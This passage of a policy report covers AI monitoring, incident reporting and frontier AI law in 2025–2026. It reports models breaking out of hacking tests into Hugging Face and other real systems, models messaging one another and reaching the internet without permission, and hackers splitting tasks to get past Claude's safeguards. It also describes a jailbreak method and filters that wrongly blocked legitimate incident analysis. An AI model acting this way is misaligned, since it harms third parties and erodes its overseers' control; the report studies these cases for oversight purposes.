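*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

For half the flags to be right, *f* would have to fall to about *pt*. The filter would then wrongly flag less than one harmless user in a million, which is less than a thousandth of the rate in the example.

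Human reviewers remove most of the mistaken flags. If each flag took five minutes to read, the reviews would require about 210 full-time workers. The number of users they report depends on their reporting rule. A broad rule might cover anyone who seems to be seriously considering violence, while a strict rule might require a target, a method and a time.

| | Dangerous users | Harmless users |
|---|---|---|
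| Use the chatbot | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the filter | 90 | About 100,000 |
| Reported under the broad rule | 72 | 1,000 |
| Reported under the strict rule | 18 | 10 |

Under the strict rule, nearly two-thirds of the reports are correct, but the company fails to report 82 of the 100 dangerous users. The broad rule catches 54 more of them and produces 990 more mistaken reports a week. Better filters would improve both results, but someone would still have to decide how many mistaken reports to accept for each correct one.

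Large hacking operations are easier to detect than a single person's plans, because they can involve thousands of requests and reviewers can judge the whole pattern.

### What companies saw that governments might not

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude to break into organisations' systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them. Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

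The hackers had told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate. This worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. Anthropic then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and passing intelligence to the authorities.

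While a victim's security staff might notice a strange login, Anthropic could see the hackers' instructions to Claude and the other targets on their list, including some they had not yet broken into. But it could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic did not publish its evidence for blaming China. It also did not say whether any agency already knew about the operation, so the case doesn't show that governments would have missed it.

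OpenAI had an even more direct view of the Russian influence campaigns it described in October 2026, because the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). These reports revealed campaigns that had not previously been attributed to Russia. The operators had reason to exaggerate their success, so OpenAI checked how far the campaigns had spread. It found that false stories placed in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts.

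*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes one Russian operation that ran a front organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they worked for, wrote much of its published research themselves, so software that detects AI-written text would have flagged little of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian network used seven fake Western journalists and nearly 100 articles.

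OpenAI closed the accounts, but a ban cuts off access to only one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) had already reported that the company was increasingly finding attackers who used several companies' models. One apparently Russian group used ChatGPT to write prompts for another company's video generator. OpenAI could see the prompts and the other company could see the videos, so each would learn more if they shared what they found. An intelligence agency might add what it knew about the people paying for the work.

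### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. The dead included an educator and five children aged 11 to 13, and the attack wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Its software had flagged conversations describing gun violence, and reviewers had considered telling the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, later told the Canadian government that they found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the law firm Edelson in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted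 Police only after the shooting, as the force confirmed in the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026).

The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered a second account only after the attacker's name became public.

Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and three other ministers met OpenAI on 24 February. Two days later O'Leary promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the thresholds that trigger automatic flags. She also wrote that experts in mental health and behaviour now help with difficult cases, and that under new criteria reviewers can report a user even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. She said that under these criteria OpenAI would have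 reported the account it banned in June.

OpenAI had started revising its criteria several months before O'Leary wrote. When a company broadens its criteria, it could also recheck the accounts it has recently banned. That would take much less work than reviewing every conversation again, and it might find people who meet the new criteria but did not meet the old ones.

In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The same week, *Mother Jones* published what it said were the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, without disclosing its sources (The Canadian Press, *'Horrifying': Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats*, 2026). The journalist who wrote the article said the chatbot had taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, and the federal government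 said the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI*, 2026).

A police report in June might have prevented the shooting, but nobody can know. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, and officers might have visited and found no grounds to act. Police might also have known things about the attacker that OpenAI didn't, which is a good reason to let them judge uncertain cases. The new criteria look clearly better for this one account, but their drawbacks depend on how many harmless people OpenAI also reports under them, and O'Leary gave no figure for that.

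The privacy objection is about those people. Users tell chatbots about violent fantasies, abusive partners and suicidal thoughts, sometimes because they don't dare tell anyone else. In the invented example, the police would receive 52,000 mistaken reports a year under the broad rule. Some would lead to frightening police visits, and others might leave a harmless person in a police file. If users come to expect this, people who need help may stop asking for it, and dangerous users may move to a model that runs on their own computer, where no company can monitor them.

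O'Leary acknowledged the tension between privacy and public safety. Users already lose some privacy when OpenAI's staff read flagged conversations, but a report to the police is a much more serious intrusion because the police can search a home or arrest someone. OpenAI could make its rule easier to judge by publishing how many users it reports and how often the police find a real threat. O'Leary promised to work on transparency about reporting but did not commit to publishing those figures.

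### Watching models inside the company

Developers also have to monitor the models they use internally. These models write code, run experiments and take security tests, often with fewer safeguards than the public versions. The danger can come from what the model does on its own, so there may be no suspicious customer to ban. A second AI system therefore reads the model's actions and written reasoning, and alerts staff to anything worrying.

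Most of what such a system flags will be harmless here too, since a model that tries an unusual command is usually fixing a bug. But a company can pause its own experiment without accusing anyone, so it can tolerate far more false alarms than it could with customers. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI announced that for the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

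The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the experiment to continue. It works only if the monitoring covers the experiment and the people on duty are willing to stop it. Outsiders can rarely check either condition, and METR's doubts about Anthropic's monitoring were based on examples the public could not see.

### When developers' own models broke into other systems

OpenAI adopted the 30-minute rule after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while looking for the answers to a hacking test they were taking. OpenAI already monitored many training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but it had not turned on that monitoring for this test. It later calculated that its newest monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

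OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed that models were leaving one another messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a hacking test in which models were doing similar things. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the models' activity knocked out an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI rebuilt the server and told the server software's maker about a flaw the models had exploited. The leaders handling the outage did not understand the significance of the messages, and testing resumed on 7 July.

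The models broke into Hugging Face four days later. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, shut it down and reported it to law enforcement. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know whose model was responsible (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own models on 20 July, after another internal alert, and told Hugging Face the same day.

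Meanwhile, Hugging Face staff had asked leading commercial models to help analyse the attack. The models' safety filters mistakenly blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the staff used a freely downloadable Chinese model instead. If OpenAI had recognised sooner that the attack was its own, it could have offered Hugging Face approved access to its models during the emergency rather than afterwards.

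OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted the search of Anthropic's test records that found three of the four Claude break-ins. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in the most serious of the three, a fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

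| | OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | From 11 July | From April |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in old test records |
| Developer identified its own models | 20 July | 24 July |
| Developer told the victims | 20 July | 27 July, though it could not reach one |
| Developer told the public | 21 July | 30 July |

Both companies told the victims within days of realising what had happened. Most of the delay came before that, as Anthropic took up to three months to notice. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. A legal deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident would therefore have done little to shorten these delays. A duty to monitor risky tests as they run would have helped more.

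Meta disclosed a similar breakout, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of troubling model behaviour. OpenAI's agents had breached an Australian government website and posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The total is much less alarming than it sounds, because it includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the episodes are not known to have harmed anyone. But the number still matters for reporting, because an agency that received every episode would have to search for the serious ones, much like the reviewers in the invented example.

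### Who should decide what companies report

At present companies mostly use their own judgement about when to report a user. Their staff can read a whole conversation in context, and they can change a rule within days. But each company may set a different threshold, and each has reasons not to report, since a report can bring bad publicity, lawsuits and angry customers. After a public tragedy, a company may instead start reporting too many people to protect itself.

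Legal criteria are more predictable and apply to every company, but lawmakers have to anticipate what will matter. According to Mission Local, a state emergency official told a hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under California's AI law. But if the law is vague, companies that fear a fine will report almost anything.

A shared body could collect reports from all the developers, compare them and refine the criteria as cases accumulate. As with distillation, it might notice one group using several companies' models. In September 2026 three state lawmakers, from California, New York and Illinois, asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such a pact could set up a shared body. If the companies ran it, they might choose a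 reporting threshold that suited them. A central store of users' private conversations would also be a target for hackers and governments.

The best arrangement probably depends on the kind of danger. A law can require developers to report by a deadline each time their model enters someone else's computer without permission, because whether that happened is a question of fact. Companies need room for judgement when they have to predict whether a troubled teenager will attack a school, since no legal definition can settle that. They should exercise that judgement within criteria that they share with one another and that police, doctors and privacy experts help to write. A shared body would help most with influence and spying campaigns, which often involve several companies' models.

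### Who should receive the reports

If reports go only to the government, other developers can't learn from them. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, without which the three victims in Anthropic's case might have waited much longer to find out. Anthropic's espionage report was also useful to defenders. MITRE, a nonprofit, added the campaign to its widely used catalogue of hacking methods. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether officials act on the reports they receive. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, as the text on CounselStack shows.

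Publication alone would be worse in an emergency. A company can't publish the name of a user who may be planning a shooting, and a public account of a software flaw helps attackers until someone fixes the flaw. Victims need details, such as which passwords to change, that would be dangerous to publish. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had broken into.

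Different people also need the information at different times. Victims need a warning within hours, even if the developer does not yet understand what happened, and police need to hear about an imminent threat just as quickly. Other developers need the technical lessons within days. The public can usually wait longer for a full account, but the amount of detail matters. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Helen Toner, the executive director of CSET, was already calling for far more detail so that others could learn from the break-in. OpenAI published its technical report about a month later, on the same day as an independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit.

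## Laws that turn company safety plans into duties (2025 to 2026)

OpenAI decided for itself what to publish about the Hugging Face break-in and when, although California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follow the same design and apply from January 2027. The European Union asks for more than these state laws do.

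In all three states, a developer writes its own plan for preventing catastrophes. The law requires it to publish the plan, follow it and report certain incidents, and the attorney general can sue if it doesn't. No official has to approve the plan or the release of a model. Companies had already promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish such plans and follow them. State law now requires the largest developers to do so, but lets them decide most of what the plans say.

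California first tried a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely and imposed duties on companies that run large computing clusters, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and commissioned an expert report, which emphasised transparency. He signed SB 53 a year later. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened that bill too.

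### What the state laws require

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above the threshold in May 2026: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The true number is probably higher, because companies rarely publish how much computing they use for training and Epoch AI has to estimate it.

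The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a large developer's plan must cover. They include capability thresholds, safeguards, how the company decides on a release, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles dangers from models it uses internally. By the time it releases a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

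Under SB 53, a company may change its plan at any time, but it has to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. This makes it harder to weaken a plan quietly, as a former employee accused OpenAI of doing in April 2025. The law still allows a company to weaken its plan, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after the legislature had agreed to revise it. She objected that the bill's duties were broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the two laws require identical plans. The wording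 differs slightly in that New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*).

New York also lets a regulator, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, write rules to implement its law. The office might therefore specify how much detail a plan needs without waiting for the legislature. *Large frontier developer disclosure* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, which they must renew every two years.

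Illinois's law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, was the first in the country to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The table compares the three laws with the European rules.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; plans and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
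| Computing threshold | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁵, or any smaller model the AI Office designates |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside checks | Company discloses whether it used any | Company discloses whether it used any | Annual audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Whistleblower protection | Mainly safety staff | None in the act | Mainly safety staff | General EU directive |
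| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. (CSIS gives Illinois's normal deadline as 15 days, but the enacted text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets 72 hours.)

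Smaller developers that pass the computing threshold must still publish basic facts about each model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalty clause in SB 53 names only large developers, so it's unclear what would happen to a smaller one that ignored the law.

### Incidents that no one has to report

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A company must report four kinds of event:

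- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

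State officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below this threshold. No one was hurt, so only the fourth kind had much chance of applying. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original one.

The rule on weights leaves a larger gap. If a foreign state stole a frontier model, the developer wouldn't have to tell California unless the theft led to someone's death or injury. By then, the thief might have been using the model for months. The definition in the law's whistleblower chapter also covers thefts that lead to property damage, so the legislature could have used broader wording here.

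New York and Illinois give companies less time to report, but they cover much the same narrow set of events. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so it cannot delay the deadline by investigating until it is certain. Neither change would have made the Hugging Face break-in reportable.

### Auditors and employees

An attorney general can't tell from a published plan whether the company followed it. Illinois addresses this by giving an auditor access to the unredacted documents. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not tie the auditor's fee to the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

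These rules resemble the conditions Anthropic has proposed for its own evaluators, but they are legally binding. The audited company can still require auditors to work on its premises and restrict what they write down. It can also redact trade secrets and security details, though it must describe what it removed and why. Because the company chooses its auditor, a firm might be lenient in order to be hired again.

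The audit mainly checks whether a company has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own plan. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls and may recommend improvements, but doesn't have to decide whether the company's thresholds are sensible. The law requires auditors to use generally accepted standards, but these barely exist for judging dangerous models.

CSIS found that California and New York both removed outside checks from their bills before they became law. But in September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system for auditing AI, with independent verification organisations, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

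Employees can reveal things that an annual audit misses. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who made a report monthly updates on the investigation.

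However, late amendments narrowed these rules to protect only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents, as Winshell (2025) describes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. An engineer outside that group who noticed a faked safety test could use California's general whistleblower law, but that law mostly protects people who report illegal acts. A dangerous practice can be legal because SB 53 leaves safety standards to the companies.

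New York removed all whistleblower protection from its act, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity. Illinois strengthened the duty to provide internal reporting channels, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

### What the European Union adds

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet these duties, and its safety and security chapter covers the same topics as the state laws. Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties in the Act.

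The European threshold is ten times lower, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ calculations falls under the EU's rules but not California's. The EU's rules have no revenue test. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces them, can also apply them to a smaller model that it considers dangerous enough.

The Code also requires developers to consider more kinds of harm than the state laws do. The state laws cover weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control, and models escaping control. The Code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. Under the Code, companies must report serious disruption of essential services within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, even if no one dies. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a much stronger candidate for a report under these rules, although OpenAI might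 have argued that they didn't apply to models in an internal test.

Signatories also agree to release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable under criteria they set in advance. Before putting the model on the market, they must send the AI Office a report explaining that judgement. The state laws require a company to describe how it makes such decisions, but they don't forbid a release that the company considers too risky unless its own plan does.

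The Code also requires companies to use outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception could be important because few organisations can do this work. Industry said the requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led work on this part of the Code, said companies should not "grade their own homework", according to CSIS.

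Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. None of the three American laws lets officials require either step.

European fines can also be much larger than American ones. In the earlier example, a company that delayed its launch by a month while its rival went ahead lost $30 million in profit. Suppose its safety plan had promised that month of extra work. An American fine of $1 million for breaking the promise would hardly affect the decision, even if the company were certain to pay it. If the company had worldwide sales of $10 billion, it could face a European fine of $300 million, and even a one-in-ten chance of paying that would cancel the gain from launching early. An American lawsuit might still hurt the company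 more than the fine itself, through bad publicity and lost customers.

### How OpenAI answers both sets of rules

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices meet both SB 53 and the EU Code. It covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and explains how the company reports on models, protects them, responds to incidents and uses outside experts.

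OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, tracked persuasion as a danger, but the 2025 version did not. None of the three state laws requires a company to assess manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it in the new document because of the European rules. Americans may benefit too, since a company that assesses a model for Europe has the results wherever it sells the model.

OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework alongside the new document, and says the older framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current law. Having two documents could matter in court, because SB 53 punishes a large developer that fails to follow "its own frontier AI framework". If a judge decided that this phrase meant only the new document, California couldn't use that clause to enforce a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework. The state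 could still act against a materially false statement about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company made it.

A cautious lawyer would therefore put the firmest promises in the document that is harder to enforce. OpenAI has given a more ordinary reason for having two documents, saying that one guides its work and the other addresses specific legal duties. Regulators could clear this up by asking each company to state which promises it accepts as legally binding.

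### Enforcement so far

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made an early complaint under SB 53 in February 2026. The group alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model rated High for cybersecurity, without the protections against misaligned behaviour that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex could not do.

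The dispute shows that a safety plan is hard to enforce when the company wrote it in ambiguous terms. Although a court can interpret an unclear promise, it can't easily punish a company for choosing the more convenient of two reasonable readings.

Neither California nor the AI Office had announced a fine under these rules by early December 2026. The AI Office had been able to impose fines for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. California's first annual summary of incident reports, due in 2027, will be anonymized, so outsiders may learn how many incidents companies reported but not which companies had them.

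The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has moved faster using a much older law. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

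The FTC is relying on its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. It doesn't need to show that a model passed a computing threshold or nearly caused a catastrophe. If a company advertised a safeguard that it had switched off, the agency could argue that the company deceived its customers. This gives voluntary safety promises some legal weight even in states without an AI law. But the FTC has less to act on when a company promises little, and it usually steps in after something has gone wrong. Its subpoenas are part of an investigation and don't establish that either company broke the law.

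### Whether the plan has to be any good

The main criticism of the state laws is that they require a company to follow its safety plan but do not require the plan to be adequate. A developer that promises 200 hours of expert testing and does 150 breaks the law, while one that promises only 20 hours and does them all complies. A company that expects enforcement therefore has a reason to promise less.

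Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) warns that the result may be "compliance theater", in which developers carefully document tests that do little to predict a catastrophe. The law firm was writing about the earlier version of the New York law, but the final version also relies on tests that companies design. CSIS describes the measures most governments agree on as a minimum common denominator and doubts they are enough.

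Legislators had reason not to set the standard themselves, because models have improved so quickly that a particular hacking test written into law in 2025 might already be useless. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because customers, investors and journalists can compare published plans, competition also limits how far a company can lower its promises. But all the leading developers could lower their promises together, and several have weakened their commitments to pause.

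*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the fullest defence of SB 53. It describes a dilemma in which regulating early may lock in bad policies, while waiting may leave people unprotected. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by requiring companies, which have most of the expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them. Public bodies can then check the companies' claims, and legislators can use what they learn to write better rules. On this view, even a weak plan is useful, because it shows where a minimum standard is needed.

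The argument is sound only if the law collects the right evidence, and the law's first big test went badly. Most of what California could have learned about the Hugging Face break-in came from reports that the companies and outside investigators chose to publish. Legislators can also learn from this gap, but only because someone disclosed the incident. The confidential summaries of internal use may be more valuable, since they cover the stage at which the break-in happened. They will help only if the emergency office has staff who can judge the quality of the assessments.

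Ziosi and colleagues say that, in addition to SB 53, California needs stronger evaluators, more information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research. Some of the people behind the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California emergency office. They therefore know unusually well how the law works, but they are not entirely independent of the companies and officials it affects.

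California legislators have already begun revising SB 53. On 7 December 2026 they introduced several AI bills, including AB 1, which *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says would bring the law "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Congress might override some state rules before the evidence is available. A draft federal bill would do so for three years.

### Britain, China and other countries

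Britain has no equivalent law and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. UK AISI can learn things about an unreleased model that no American state requires a developer to reveal, but a developer could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

China's government is more directly involved. Companies that offer generative AI to the public generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. Chinese officials can therefore stop a public service from opening, which Californian officials can't do under SB 53. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) lists further rules on labelling AI-generated material, human-like services and AI agents. However, much of the Chinese system concerns content and services for the public, and a review of what a chatbot may say won't necessarily reveal whether the model could help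 someone build a weapon.

Qiao and colleagues also compared how ready 24 countries were for dangers from frontier AI. They used public information up to 31 August 2026 to grade each country on 22 indicators in six areas: institutions, technical safety and testing, verification, monitoring and response, accountability, and international cooperation. The top two of the five grades meant that a country had fairly stable arrangements.

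Countries did best on institutions. About two-thirds had stable arrangements for setting and updating standards, and more than half had them for laws and policies. Only about a quarter had a stable system for reporting incidents and near misses, and about a fifth had one for reducing a model's risks and controlling its deployment. Cross-border warnings and joint exercises were rare. Richer countries scored higher overall, although the sample included only three lower-middle-income or low-income countries.

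The study measures what governments have publicly set up, which may differ from how well those arrangements work. A reporting system might score well even if companies ignored it, and a secret arrangement between an intelligence agency and a developer would not count towards a country's score. The report comes from a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, and its contributors include AI developers such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax. Most countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so a low score on controlling deployment may matter less for them than a low score on emergency response, where only about 40% had stable arrangements.

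## The US government enters release decisions (April to December 2026)

None of the American state laws lets an official stop a company from releasing a model. In June 2026 the federal government restricted two releases without any new law. The Commerce Department applied export rules, which led Anthropic to take two models offline, and White House offices persuaded OpenAI to offer its next model only to approved customers at first. Anthropic had voluntarily made the year's first restricted release in April.

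### Anthropic holds back Mythos

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The general-purpose model was unusually good at finding software flaws and had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to give the software industry time to prepare, according to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

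The limited release, called Project Glasswing, gave defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. At the launch, Anthropic (2026) named partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. About 50 organisations had access at first. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company was then adding about 150 more organisations, after several weeks of work with partners, the security industry and the US government.

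No law or official required any of this, but the launch caused concern in Washington. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science advisers, later said that Anthropic's chief executive had come there in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought there was some truth in the claim.

### What Executive Order 14409 sets up

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June. An executive order directs federal agencies and generally can't place new duties on private companies unless an existing law allows it. In section 3, Trump gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for models with advanced cyber abilities.

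1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is developing is a "covered frontier model".
2. Agencies measure the model's hacking abilities using a classified set of tests and compare them with a threshold.
3. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House.
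4. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access to the model, chiefly so that they can strengthen essential services against attack.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. The order puts no limit on how long the partners can have the model before everyone else. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

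Under its last clause, section 3 can't be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This protects developers less than it seems to, because the clause applies only to section 3. Section 5 preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws and gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. Commerce therefore couldn't cite the order as authority for demanding a licence, but it could still try to demand one under export law, and did so ten days later.

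The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that developers could decline to take part, that the criteria might be too narrow, and that the review might be too short to find the dangers. The order provided no new money for testing or for its planned clearinghouse for software flaws. The report also warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems would give hackers a new target.

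Three days after signing the order, Trump issued a memorandum telling national security agencies to work with industry so that agency staff could use the most advanced models. The NSA therefore had an interest in using these models as well as judging them.

### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against hacking. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards in Mythos 5, which was for a smaller group of users.

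At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone.

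Lutnick did not explain the danger in the letter. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak for the model. The method was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the method had found a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. Before launch, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

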